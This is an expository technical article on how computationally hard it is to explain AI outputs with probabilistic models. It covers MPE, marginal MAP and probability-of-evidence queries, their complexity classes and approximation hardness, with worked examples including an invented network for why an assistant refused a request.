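# The computational hardness of explaining AI outputs with probabilistic models

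## Probabilistic models of AI behaviour and the queries put to them

Many questions about why an AI system produced a particular output are questions about probability. A user who asks why an assistant refused a request wants to know the most probable cause of the refusal. A developer who asks why a filter marked an email as spam may want to know which words would be enough to make that verdict likely. Once a probability distribution covers both the output and the factors that might explain it, each question becomes a calculation on that distribution. Researchers call this calculation a query or an inference problem.

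Probability theory defines the correct answer to a query, while computational complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. Many of the basic results on the complexity of explanation date from the 1990s and 2000s, when the typical applications were medical diagnosis and fault-finding in machines. More recent research extends them to classifiers and language models. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, reduces all probabilistic reasoning to a sum rule, which adds over the possible values of unknown variables, and a product rule, which incorporates observations. He calls applying these simple rules a "computational nightmare", because the sums generally grow exponentially with the number of variables.

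### Three kinds of model

A Bayesian network describes a set of variables by means of a directed acyclic graph: arrows join the variables, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. As Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, define it, the probability of a complete set of values is the product of the matching table entries:

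Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ Pr(xᵢ | uᵢ)

Here uᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, gives a small fictitious medical network in which metastatic cancer makes a brain tumour more likely and a tumour makes headaches worse. In its headache table, the probability of a severe headache is 0.70 with a tumour and 0.30 without one.

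This format is very compact. Fifty two-valued variables have 2⁵⁰ joint values, about a million billion, but if no variable has more than two parents, 200 table rows are enough to describe the whole distribution. This compactness also makes queries difficult, because a query may range over all the joint values while the input has only 200 rows.

Researchers can build such a network for an AI agent as well as for a patient. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, build two. One describes how the agent arrives at its behaviour, and the other, with the same structure but its own probabilities, describes how a human observer expects the agent to arrive at it. For an agent with beliefs B, intentions Π and observable behaviour O, the network is

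Pr(B, Π, O) = Pr(O | Π) · Pr(Π | B) · Pr(B)

For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, Π is instead a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action A in each state S, and the network becomes

Pr(Π, S, A) = Pr(A | Π, S) · Pr(Π) · Pr(S)

An observer can use Bayes' rule to infer an agent's probable policy from an observed state and action. In Persiani and Hellström's test environment, the agent moved through tunnels with cells of several colours, and each policy favoured one colour, so inferring the policy meant inferring the favoured colour. To explain a decision, their method searches for the parts of the input that, when highlighted, maximise the probability that the observer's network assigns to the agent's actual policy. They have only preliminary, qualitative results for these explanations. In a user study from their earlier work on robot plans, a program chose which planned actions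 to announce so as to reveal the most about the robot's intention. Participants guessed the intention much sooner than when they heard the actions in forward or reverse order. The program tried every combination of actions to find the best one, which works for short plans, but a plan of 20 actions has 15,504 subsets of five.

A classifier, such as a spam filter, is a function f that assigns an input with n features to one of several classes. The function alone doesn't show which inputs are common and which are rare. Peharz notes that training a neural classifier produces an estimate of Pr(Y | X), the probability of label Y given features X, which gives no meaningful way to predict some of the features from the others. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore pair f with a distribution D over inputs. They consider general distributions, which can take any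 form; empirical distributions, which come from a finite dataset such as a sample of the training data; and independent distributions, in which no feature helps predict another. An empirical distribution can preserve complicated dependencies between features that an independent one omits, and how hard it is to compute an explanation can vary considerably with the type of distribution. Given f and D, one can ask how probable it is that the class stays the same when certain features keep their values and the rest are drawn from D.

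A language model is a probability distribution over strings, in the definition used by Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. An autoregressive model gives the probability of each next token (a word or a piece of a word) from all the earlier tokens, and the probability of a complete string y of m tokens is the product of these:

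p(y) = p(end | y) · ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to m

Suppose a model gives the token "I" a probability of 0.5 at the start, "refuse" 0.1 after "I", and the symbol "end", which closes the string, 0.2 after "I refuse". The complete string "I refuse" then has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. Dropping the last factor gives 0.05, the probability that a string begins with "I refuse". This probability is defined as a sum over infinitely many continuations, but the factorisation gives it without summing. There is no such shortcut for the probability that a model produces a harmful answer, which Re and colleagues list among the quantities of interest in AI safety. It is a sum over every harmful string, and in practice researchers estimate it by sampling.

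In all three cases, the answer to a query describes the model, and it applies to the AI system only as far as the model matches the system.

### Evidence, explained variables and summed-out variables

A query sorts a model's variables into groups. The evidence is the set of variables with observed values, such as the output to be explained. The explained variables are those whose most probable joint value the questioner wants to know. Any others are summed-out variables, which are neither observed nor asked about. They may still affect the output, so the calculation has to add up the probabilities of all their possible values.

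In Kwisthout's medical network, a doctor might observe severe headaches, impaired memory and a CT scan that shows no tumour, and ask about metastatic cancer and Paget's disease. These two diseases are the explained variables. The summed-out variables are a possible brain tumour, which the scan may have missed, and the level of calcium in the blood. The most probable joint value is that the patient has neither disease.

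Let e denote the values of the observed variables, q those of the explained variables, v those of the summed-out variables, and x those of all the unobserved variables. Three queries cover most of the questions that arise from dividing the variables this way.

The probability of evidence adds up every way in which the observation could have come about:

Pr(e) = Σₓ Pr(x, e)

The most probable explanation, or MPE, is the single most probable joint value of all the unobserved variables, so that every one of them counts as explained:

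MPE(e) = argmaxₓ Pr(x, e)

where "argmax" means the value that makes the expression largest. Marginal MAP (for "maximum a posteriori") is the most probable joint value of the explained variables after the others have been summed out:

MMAP(e) = argmax over q of Σᵥ Pr(q, v, e)

Many textbooks write these queries with the conditional probability Pr(q | e) instead of Pr(q, e). As Kwisthout points out, the most probable value is the same either way, because conditioning divides every candidate's probability by the same number, Pr(e).

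In the network for an agent with beliefs and intentions, an observer who has seen behaviour o may want to know the most probable intention behind it, whatever the agent believed. This is the π that maximises Σ_b Pr(o | π) · Pr(π | b) · Pr(b), and finding it is a marginal MAP query with the belief b summed out. If the observer instead wants the most probable pair of belief and intention, nothing is summed out and the query is an MPE.

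### A worked example: why did the assistant refuse?

MPE and marginal MAP can give different explanations of the same output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant has refused a request. C is the cause, which is "safety rule" with probability 0.06, "misreading" with probability 0.04 and "none" with probability 0.90. D is a further detail. Under "safety rule", D is the rule that applied, which is a, b or c with equal probability. Under "misreading", D is always d, and under "none" it is always e. The assistant refuses exactly when D is a, b, c or d. As a Bayesian network, this is a chain with an arrow from C to D and another from D to the refusal.

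| Cause C | Detail D | Joint probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety rule | a | 0.02 | refuses |
| safety rule | b | 0.02 | refuses |
| safety rule | c | 0.02 | refuses |
| misreading | d | 0.04 | refuses |
| none | e | 0.90 | complies |

The evidence is the refusal, whose probability is the sum of the first four rows, 0.10. The MPE is the most probable of those rows, "misreading" with detail d, at 0.04, compared with 0.02 for each rule. Marginal MAP with C as the explained variable first sums out D, which gives 0.06 for "safety rule" and 0.04 for "misreading", so the answer is "safety rule". Given the refusal, their probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent respectively, found by dividing each figure by 0.10.

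Each result is correct for its own query, but it would be a mistake to compute the MPE, read off its value for C and present "misreading" as the most probable cause. Park and Darwiche describe this as a common shortcut in the diagnosis of technical systems, where an engineer wants the most probable state of health of the components but the model also contains their inputs and outputs. They warn that the values an MPE assigns to the health variables are usually not the most probable combination of values for those variables. Picking the most probable state of each component separately does not help either, because two faults may each be probable alone but rarely occur together.

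The MPE also depends on how finely the modeller describes details that nobody asked about. If the model did not distinguish the three rules, "safety rule" would occupy a single row with probability 0.06, and the MPE would switch to it. If the model distinguished two equally likely rules, each row would have probability 0.03, and the MPE would go back to "misreading". Marginal MAP over C returns "safety rule" in every version, since the probabilities of its rows always add up to 0.06. This is a strong reason to prefer marginal MAP for a question about causes, although it requires a sum for every candidate cause. That sum has at most three terms in the example, but it could have 2⁵⁰ if 50 two-valued details replaced D.

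### Conflicting names

Researchers use the same few abbreviations for different queries. Kwisthout collected many names for the search for a most probable explanation, among them "maximum probability assignment", "belief revision", "scenario-based explanation" and "abductive inference". In 2011 he saw a rough consensus forming around "MPE" and "Partial MAP", the latter for marginal MAP, but it did not become general. Park and Darwiche write plain "MAP" for marginal MAP, as does Darwiche (2020) in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, where he notes that other authors use "MAP" for what he calls MPE. *BayesL* (2025), a logical framework for verifying Bayesian networks, follows Darwiche's usage and describes MAP as a "partial" and MPE as a "complete" explanation.

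In *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference*, Shorvon, Mallmann-Trenn and Watson (2026) use "MAP" for both queries and "MMAP" specifically for the one with summed-out variables. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) use "MAP" for the query that finds a language model's most probable complete string, which involves no summing out. The UAI Competition, a contest for inference software, calls the search over all variables "MAP" in its 2022 announcement and "MPE" in its *Probabilistic Inference Tasks*. Whatever the label, a query is marginal MAP if its formula contains a sum inside the maximisation.

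### Complexity classes and their standard problems

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it never takes more steps than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. Complexity theorists consider such algorithms efficient, unlike those that need something like 2ⁿ steps. For a Bayesian network, the input size is essentially the size of the graph and its tables. Kwisthout warns that a modeller can cheat on this measure by replacing n two-valued variables with one variable that has 2ⁿ values. Many queries would then take polynomial time in the input size, but only because the table had become exponentially large.

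Much of the theory deals with yes-or-no questions, known as decision problems, so Park and Darwiche attach a threshold p to each query. The MPE query becomes whether some x has Pr(x, e) > p, the probability-of-evidence query whether Pr(e) > p, and the marginal MAP query whether some q has Pr(q, e) > p. In the example, with the refusal as evidence and p = 0.05, the answer is no for MPE (0.04), yes for the probability of evidence (0.10) and yes for marginal MAP (0.06).

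Complexity theorists use reductions to compare how hard problems are. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so any efficient algorithm for B yields one for A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it. If it also belongs to the class, it is complete for the class, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class. An oracle is a hypothetical device that solves any instance of a given problem in a single step. The notation NP^PP means the class NP with an oracle for problems in PP.

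The standard problems for the relevant complexity classes all concern Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false variables with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not". The formula φ = x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), for example, has three variables and therefore eight possible assignments. Three of these make φ true, because x₁ has to be true along with at least one of x₂ and x₃. In the table, x is an assignment to all n variables. For the last problem, the assignment is split into y and z, where z covers m variables. The sign # before a set means the number of its members.

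| Class | Standard problem | Question | Answer for φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP | SAT | Is there an x with φ(x) = 1? | Yes |
| #P | #SAT | What is #{x : φ(x) = 1}? | 3 |
| PP | MAJSAT | Is #{x : φ(x) = 1} > 2ⁿ/2? | No: 3 of 8 |
| NP^PP | E-MAJSAT | Is there a y with #{z : φ(y, z) = 1} > 2ᵐ/2? | Yes: if y sets x₁ to true, 3 of 4 |

An NP problem may have exponentially many candidate solutions, but any one of them can be checked in polynomial time. For SAT, one checks a candidate by substituting its values into the formula and evaluating it. The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, where the task is to count the solutions. PP contains the related yes-or-no problems, where the task is to decide whether more than half of the candidates are solutions.

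Random sampling can estimate a majority, as an opinion poll does, but the majorities that define PP can be too thin to detect efficiently this way. The answer to MAJSAT can depend on a single one of the 2ⁿ assignments, and Kwisthout notes that distinguishing such a margin from a tie by repeated random trials would take exponentially many trials.

A short reduction, which Kwisthout also gives, proves that PP is at least as powerful as NP. Given any formula φ with n variables, the reduction adds a new variable xₙ₊₁ and forms ψ = φ ∨ xₙ₊₁. Exactly half of the assignments to ψ set xₙ₊₁ to true, and all of these satisfy ψ. The other half satisfy ψ only if they satisfy φ. More than half of all assignments therefore satisfy ψ if and only if φ has at least one solution, so any method for solving MAJSAT can also solve SAT. For the formula in the table, ψ has 8 + 3 = 11 satisfying assignments out of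 16.

E-MAJSAT is a search over choices of y, of which there may be exponentially many, and checking each choice means solving a MAJSAT problem over z. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk introduced the problem in the 1990s, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, to analyse planning under uncertainty, where a planner must choose a plan before chance determines whether it succeeds. Marginal MAP has the same structure, with the explained variables corresponding to y and the summed-out variables to z. The threshold versions of MPE, the probability of evidence and marginal MAP are complete for NP, PP and NP^PP respectively.

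The classes form a chain, NP ⊆ PP ⊆ NP^PP, and Park and Darwiche describe equality between any of them as very unlikely. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for PP can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that begins with NP. This suggests that the step from NP to PP is probably large. However, no one has proved that any of these classes differ. It is not even known whether NP-complete problems lack polynomial-time algorithms, so any claim that a query is intractable assumes that they do.

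Hardness also describes only the worst case. Under that assumption, no algorithm solves a hard problem efficiently on every input, but large families of inputs may still be easy. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves every instance of size n in at most f(k) · nᶜ steps, where f is any computable function and c is a constant independent of n and k. Any exponential growth is then confined to k, so even an NP-hard problem becomes manageable when k is small. For Bayesian networks, the best-known such parameter is treewidth, which is low when the variables form small clusters with few connections between them.

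## Why explanation queries differ in difficulty

MPE, the probability of evidence and marginal MAP belong to different complexity classes because MPE only requires a search, the probability of evidence only requires a sum, and marginal MAP requires a sum for every candidate in the search. A single type of Bayesian network, built from a Boolean formula, is enough to prove that all three are hard.

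### One network and three queries

Park and Darwiche turn a formula φ with n variables into a network. Each variable of φ becomes a two-valued network variable that has no parents and is true with probability 1/2. Each logical operator also becomes a network variable. Its parents are the operator's inputs, and its probability table is the operator's truth table. For example, an "and" node is true with probability 1 if both its parents are true and with probability 0 otherwise. The node V, which represents the outermost operator, has the truth value of the whole formula. If no operator has more than two inputs, no table needs more than four rows, so the construction takes polynomial time.

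The formula φ = x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃) produces five nodes: three for the variables, an "and" node with parents x₂ and x₃, and an "or" node V with parents x₁ and the "and" node. Each of the eight assignments to x₁, x₂ and x₃ has probability 1/8 and fixes the values of the other two nodes. The evidence is that V is true. Five assignments are compatible with it: the four in which x₁ is true, and the one in which x₁ is false but x₂ and x₃ are both true.

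| Query, given that V is true | Value for φ | Threshold | Meaning of a value above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 1/8 | 0 | Some assignment satisfies φ |
| Probability of evidence | 5/8 | 1/2 | Most assignments satisfy φ |
| Marginal MAP over x₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 | For some value of x₁, most assignments to x₂ and x₃ satisfy φ |

For MPE, every assignment that satisfies the formula has joint probability 1/2ⁿ with the evidence, and every other assignment has probability 0. An explanation with nonzero probability therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so an efficient algorithm for MPE would solve SAT. The threshold version of MPE is also in NP, because multiplying one entry from each table gives a candidate's probability, and it is therefore NP-complete. Kwisthout gives this proof alongside an older one by Shimony, who showed in 1994 that the problem stays NP-hard even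 if every variable has two values, at most two parents and at most two children.

The probability of evidence is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. Deciding whether it exceeds 1/2 means solving MAJSAT, so the decision version of the query is PP-complete. Computing the probability exactly is #P-complete because it requires counting the solutions.

For marginal MAP, let the first k variables of the formula be the explained variables, and let #q be the number of satisfying assignments that agree with a candidate q. Summing out everything else gives

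Pr(q, V = true) = #q / 2ⁿ

There are 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ ways to complete q, so the fraction of completions that satisfy the formula is f = #q / 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Substituting this into the equation gives

Pr(q, V = true) = f / 2ᵏ

The fraction f exceeds 1/2 exactly when this probability exceeds 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, so the marginal MAP query with that threshold has the same answer as E-MAJSAT. In the example, k is 1 and the threshold is 1/4. If x₁ is true, all four completions satisfy φ and the probability is 1/2. If x₁ is false, only one does and the probability is 1/8. The answer is yes because the probability exceeds the threshold when x₁ is true.

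Marginal MAP is in NP^PP because a single call to a PP oracle can check whether a candidate q scores above the threshold. Littman and colleagues had already proved that E-MAJSAT is NP^PP-complete, so marginal MAP is too.

### Long clauses and the cost of stating a probability

These proofs depend on majority problems being hard when formulas can take any form. Complexity theorists often work with formulas that join clauses with "and", where each clause joins literals (variables or their negations) with "or". *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (Akmal and Williams, 2021) proved that, for any fixed limit on clause length, a linear-time algorithm can decide whether at least half of all assignments satisfy such a formula. Many researchers had assumed that MAJSAT would stay as hard under such a limit, because SAT remains NP-complete even when each clause has at most three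 literals. E-MAJSAT, also defined with "at least half", is only NP-complete when the limit is three or more.

Part of the reason is that a few short clauses can rule out a majority. Only 7/8 of assignments satisfy a clause with three entries, and only (7/8)⁶, or about 45 per cent, satisfy six such clauses with no variables in common. A formula that contains six of these clauses therefore fails the majority test. If a formula has no such set, every three-entry clause contains at least one of a small group of variables, and the algorithm can exploit this structure. Adding just one clause of unlimited length to clauses of up to four entries makes the majority problem PP-complete again.

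The completeness results for Bayesian networks still hold because the construction works for any formula. The threshold in a network query is also part of the input and may be exponentially small. Akmal and Williams note that comparing the number of solutions with such a freely chosen threshold is PP-complete even for three-literal clauses. The mistake does affect some published proofs. For example, Kwisthout lists MPE as PP-complete when the threshold applies to Pr(x | e) rather than Pr(x, e), citing a reduction from MAJSAT with three-literal clauses.

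The conditional version is hard because it requires counting. In the network for φ, each satisfying assignment has probability 1/5 given that V is true, or in general one divided by the number of solutions, so a threshold on this probability is a threshold on the number of solutions. A developer can find the most probable explanation without knowing Pr(e), but calculating its probability given the output requires computing Pr(e), which is a counting problem. Conditioning doesn't make marginal MAP harder in this way, because marginal MAP already requires counting.

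### Restrictions that leave marginal MAP hard

Few models of real systems consist of truth tables, but marginal MAP is still hard when probabilities are less extreme. Park and Darwiche prove that it is NP^PP-complete for networks of depth 2 with two-valued variables, no evidence, and every table entry between 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε, for any fixed ε above 0.

In the network for this proof, the operator nodes have no parents and are true with probability 1/2, so an "and" node can be true while its inputs are false. Additional "weight" variables make such inconsistencies less probable. Each operator has r weight variables, which are each true with probability 1/2 + ε if the operator's value fits its inputs and 1/2 otherwise. The outermost operator has another r, which are each true with probability 1/2 + ε if the operator is true and 1/2 if it is false.

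If all the weight variables are true, an assignment that satisfies the formula and has every operator right is at least (1 + 2ε)ʳ times as probable as one that doesn't. When r is large enough, a single correct assignment is more than twice as probable as all the incorrect ones combined. The score of a candidate q, divided by a known constant, then lies between #q and #q + 1/2, which is precise enough to tell whether q has a majority. The r required grows only linearly with the size of the formula. For φ, which has three variables and two operators, it is 211 when ε = 0.01, so the network needs 633 weight variables.

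The weight variables can be added to the explained variables instead of being treated as evidence. The maximum stays the same because each weight variable is at least as likely to be true as false, whatever values the other variables take.

An efficient randomised algorithm by Dagum and Luby can approximate the probability of evidence when the number of observed variables is bounded and the table entries are bounded away from 0. Park and Darwiche explain that marginal MAP differs because the explained variables act as evidence whenever an algorithm scores a candidate. Even a marginal MAP query with no evidence can therefore involve scoring candidates that fix hundreds of variables.

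Finding a cause that makes the output probable, with Pr(e | q) above a threshold, is as hard as finding the most probable cause given the output. Kwisthout reports that this problem is also NP^PP-complete. In the reduction from E-MAJSAT, all candidates have the same prior probability, 1/2ᵏ, so both criteria rank them identically. A harder problem is to find values for one group of variables that keep the joint probability above a threshold for every possible value of a second group, with a third group summed out. This problem is complete for NP with an oracle for NP^PP. Restricting the shape of the network reduces the difficulty more than changing the question does, although marginal MAP remains NP-hard even on polytrees.

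### The number of explained variables

Suppose a network has n unobserved variables, of which k are explained and n − k are summed out. If k is 0, marginal MAP is the same as computing the probability of evidence, and if k is n, it is the same as MPE. Park and Darwiche also analyze the cases in between.

If k grows no faster than the logarithm of n, there are only polynomially many candidates. For example, ten explained variables with two values each have 1,024 joint values. An algorithm can score each candidate with one call to a PP oracle, so the problem is in P^PP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with such an oracle. If instead n − k grows no faster than the logarithm of n, each sum has only polynomially many terms, so a candidate can be scored in polynomial time and the problem is in NP.

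If either k or n − k may grow as nᵋ instead of logarithmically, for any fixed ε above 0, the problem is NP^PP-complete again. The proof pads a hard instance with irrelevant variables. Suppose that an instance has 100 unobserved variables and one adds 9,900 summed-out variables with no parents or children. Each new variable's probabilities add up to 1, so no candidate's score changes. But n is now 10,000, and at most √n = 100 variables are explained. To limit the number of summed-out variables instead, one adds explained variables that are certain to take a particular value.

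Many questions about AI systems have only a few possible answers. For example, a user may ask whether a safety rule, a misreading or neither caused a refusal. Comparing the three answers is trivial, but computing the probability of each can still be very hard because it requires summing over the model's other variables. By contrast, an explanation that assigns a value to every internal variable needs no such sums, but the number of candidate explanations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

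### Checking that an explanation is the best

The threshold versions of these queries determine only whether some explanation's probability exceeds a given value, but a person who asks for an explanation usually wants the best one. An algorithm can find the highest probability by binary search, checking whether any candidate scores above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, in a number of rounds polynomial in the input size. Finding an MPE is complete for FP^NP, the class of functions computable in polynomial time with an NP oracle. Kwisthout compares it to the travelling salesman problem, which is in the same class. Finding a marginal MAP explanation is complete for the corresponding class with an NP^PP oracle.

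It is also hard to confirm that a given explanation is the most probable. Kwisthout describes a proof by Bodlaender and colleagues that builds a network from a logical formula. The network has a uniformly distributed variable for each variable in the formula and one more, Y. Each clause has a node that is true with probability 3/4 if Y is true or the variables' values satisfy the clause, and 1/2 otherwise. A final node, D, is true with probability 1/2 if Y is true and 3/4 if Y is false.

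Suppose all the clause nodes and D are true. Ignoring a constant shared by all candidates, an explanation in which Y is true scores (3/4)ᶜ × 1/2. If Y is false, an assignment that satisfies the whole formula scores higher, at (3/4)ᶜ × 3/4. An assignment that violates any clause scores at most (3/4)ᶜ⁻¹ × 1/2 × 3/4, which equals the score with Y true. An explanation with Y true is therefore best, or tied for best, exactly when the formula has no solution.

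An auditor can quickly compute the joint probability of a developer's explanation if no variables have to be summed out. Confirming that no explanation is more probable is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution, and finding a more probable one is NP-hard.

### Approximation within a factor

If the best explanation is out of reach, one might accept an approximation. Let M be the highest score that any candidate achieves. An algorithm approximates it within a factor f > 1 if its answer M′ always satisfies

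M / f ≤ M′ ≤ f · M

Park and Darwiche prove that this is NP-hard for marginal MAP for any f, even one that grows with the size of the network. Their proof uses the first network, with evidence that the formula is true. If the formula has no solution, every candidate scores 0, so M is 0 and, by the two bounds, M′ is too. If it has a solution, M is positive, and so is M′, because M′ is at least M / f. Checking whether M′ is zero therefore solves SAT, however large f is.

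The proof requires zero probabilities, which come from the truth tables of the operators. If every table entry is positive, every candidate has a positive score, so the test cannot distinguish the two cases. Any explanation is then within some factor of the best, which makes that approximation trivial to achieve. In a network of 100 two-valued variables with all entries between 0.49 and 0.51, for example, the factor is at most (0.51/0.49)¹⁰⁰, or about 55.

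Good approximations remain hard to find even when all entries are positive. In the depth-2 network, with the weight variables observed to be true, an assignment that satisfies the formula and gives every operator its correct value is at least (1 + 2ε)ʳ times as probable as any assignment that does not. An MPE algorithm guaranteed to come within a smaller factor of the optimum would have to return such an assignment whenever one existed, and would therefore solve SAT. Doubling r squares the gap but only roughly doubles the size of the network. Without zeros, the hardness result therefore no longer covers every approximation factor, but it still covers factors that grow exponentially.

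### Settling for a "good enough" explanation

Finding the best explanation is NP-hard, and Kwisthout argues that finding a good enough one is also NP-hard for any reasonable definition of "good enough". He considers definitions based on a ratio to the best probability, on a function of the input size, and on an absolute threshold. Some cognitive scientists assume that the mind gets around this hardness by settling for approximate answers, reasoning that Kwisthout calls "fundamentally flawed". In his view, restricting the structure of the network sometimes makes the problem tractable, but accepting a less than optimal explanation does not, because the hardness does not come from requiring the optimum.

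The claim about absolute thresholds needs a qualification, because MPE is easy when the joint probability must exceed a fixed positive threshold, such as 0.01. In the reduction from SAT, a satisfying explanation has a joint probability of only 1/2ⁿ, so the threshold has to be zero or shrink as the network grows. With a threshold of 0.01, an algorithm can assign values to the variables one at a time, parents before children, and discard any partial assignment whose probability falls to 0.01 or below. Partial assignments at the same stage are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1 and fewer than 100 can survive. Kwisthout's overview includes a method of this kind by Bodlaender and colleagues.

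This exception has limited use for explaining detailed outputs. The joint probability of an explanation and an output cannot exceed the probability of the output, which is often far below 0.01 for a paragraph of text. A threshold on the conditional probability would avoid this problem, but Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij report in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that finding an explanation with a conditional probability of at least q is NP-hard for any q strictly between 0 and 1.

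An approximate explanation may also be close to the best one in some way other than probability. *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015) distinguishes four kinds of approximation and finds all of them intractable in general.

| Approximation by | Guarantee | Restrictions under which it stays hard |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The explanation's probability is within a fixed ratio of the best | Two-valued variables, at most three parents, no evidence |
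| Structure | At least one explained variable has the value it has in the best explanation | At most three values and three parents, nothing summed out |
| Rank | The explanation is among the m most probable, for a fixed m | Two-valued variables, at most two parents, one observed variable, nothing summed out |
| Expectation | A randomised algorithm finds the best explanation with a probability clearly above 1/2 | Same as for rank |

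The result for rank has a simple proof. If an algorithm could always find one of the three most probable explanations, we could use it to find the most probable one. We add an explained variable with three equally likely values and no connection to the rest of the network. Each original explanation then splits into three equally probable copies, so the copies of the most probable explanation take the top three places. The algorithm must return one of these copies, and deleting the added variable from it gives the most probable explanation for the original network.

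The hardness of expectation depends on a slightly different assumption, that some problems in NP have no efficient randomised solution. If an efficient randomised algorithm for expectation had a success rate clearly above 1/2, repeating it could achieve almost any reliability, so it could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. Complexity theorists consider this about as unlikely as P = NP.

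Modellers nevertheless often find that approximate algorithms run fast and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues reply that these algorithms do well on a limited range of inputs, for which the problem is tractable, while the models they are meant to approximate cover a much wider range. They recommend stating the restriction on inputs explicitly and proving that it makes the problem tractable.

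### Listing the next-best explanations

A single explanation can mislead if another is almost as probable. Kwisthout's *Complexity Results for Enumerating MPE and Partial MAP* gives the example of a doctor who wants to prescribe medication that covers several plausible causes. Comparing the best explanation with the second-best also indicates how good the best one is and how sensitive it is to changes in the model's probabilities.

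Finding the j-th most probable explanation, where j is part of the input, is much harder than finding the most probable one. Kwisthout proves that when no variables are summed out, the problem is complete for FP^PP, the class of functions computable in polynomial time with a PP oracle. The problem involves counting because an explanation is in j-th place only if exactly j − 1 others rank above it, and j can be exponentially large.

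His reduction uses the network with one node per operator but replaces the probability of 1/2 for each variable of the formula. Variable xᵢ is true with probability

pᵢ = 1/2 − (2ⁱ − 1) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

For φ these probabilities are 7/16, 5/16 and 1/16. The five solutions then all have different probabilities.

| Rank | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Probability (out of 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false | 1,155 |
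| 2 | true | true | false | 525 |
| 3 | true | false | true | 77 |
| 4 | false | true | true | 45 |
| 5 | true | true | true | 35 |

Reading each row from x₃ back to x₁ as a binary number, with 1 for true and 0 for false, gives the solutions in increasing order: 1, 3, 5, 6, 7. The j-th most probable explanation is therefore the j-th solution in numerical order. Toda showed that finding this solution is complete for FP^PP. For j = 3, it is the middle one of the five solutions, and identifying it requires knowing how many solutions are on each side.

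When some variables are summed out, an algorithm has to count to score each explanation and count again to establish its rank. Kwisthout shows that this version is complete for the class of functions computable with an oracle for PP^PP, in which the PP computation itself has a PP oracle. He considers this version more relevant in practice because real networks tend to contain variables nobody can observe. For example, ALARM, a well-known medical network, has 16 observable variables and 13 intermediate ones.

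Short lists of explanations can be much easier to compute. When no variables are summed out and the network has low treewidth, an algorithm by Sy finds the j most probable explanations in time proportional to j, according to Kwisthout's overview, so finding the top ten takes about ten times as long as finding the best one. The explanations in such a list may differ only in a minor detail. *Finding dissimilar explanations in Bayesian networks* (Kwisthout, 2018) shows that finding a good enough explanation that differs in structure from the best one is at least as hard as finding the best one.

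## How elimination order and summed-out variables set the cost

Completeness results describe the hardest networks of a given type. The work needed to answer a query on a particular network depends largely on which variables the algorithm has to sum out and the order in which it removes them. Standard exact algorithms can handle many large networks when the query is an MPE or a probability of evidence, but a marginal MAP query on the same network often rules out the elimination orders that require the least computation.

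### Variable elimination

Variable elimination starts from the tables of the network, with every observed variable fixed at its observed value. It then takes the unobserved variables one at a time and repeats three steps:

1. Collect all the tables that mention the variable.
2. Multiply them into a single table, with one entry for every combination of values of the variables they mention.
3. Remove the variable from this table, either by adding up the entries that differ only in its value or by keeping the largest of them, and return the smaller table to the collection.

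Eliminating every variable leaves a single number. According to Park and Darwiche, this number is the probability of evidence if every variable is summed out, and the probability of the MPE if every variable is maximised out. For marginal MAP, the algorithm sums out every variable except the explained ones, which it maximises out. If it records which value produced each maximum, it can also recover the explanation.

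In the refusal example, fixing the refusal leaves three tables: Pr(C), Pr(D | C) and Pr(refusal | D), which is 1 for details a to d and 0 for e. Only the last two include D, so the algorithm eliminates D by multiplying them and removing D from the product. The resulting table has one entry per cause, and the algorithm multiplies it by Pr(C).

| Cause C | Pr(C) | D summed out | Times Pr(C) | D maximised out | Times Pr(C) |
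|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety rule | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 1/3 | 0.02 |
| misreading | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| none | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Summing out D gives products that add up to 0.10, the probability of the refusal. The largest of these products, 0.06, is the answer to the marginal MAP query over C. If D is maximised out instead, the largest product is 0.04, the probability of the MPE.

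The algorithm can leave Pr(C) aside while it works on D because a common factor can be multiplied in later, since ab + ac = a(b + c), and max(ab, ac) = a · max(b, c) when a is not negative. This can save a lot of computation. For example, a chain of 50 two-valued variables has 2⁵⁰ joint values, but eliminating the variables from one end of the chain never produces a table with more than four entries.

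### Width and treewidth

The largest table formed in the multiplication step determines most of the cost. Park and Darwiche define the width of an elimination order as

width = log₂(number of entries in the largest table) − 1

If every variable has two values, the width is one less than the number of variables in the largest table created during elimination. A width of 10 means that this table has 2¹¹ = 2,048 entries. The running time grows linearly with the number of variables but exponentially with the width.

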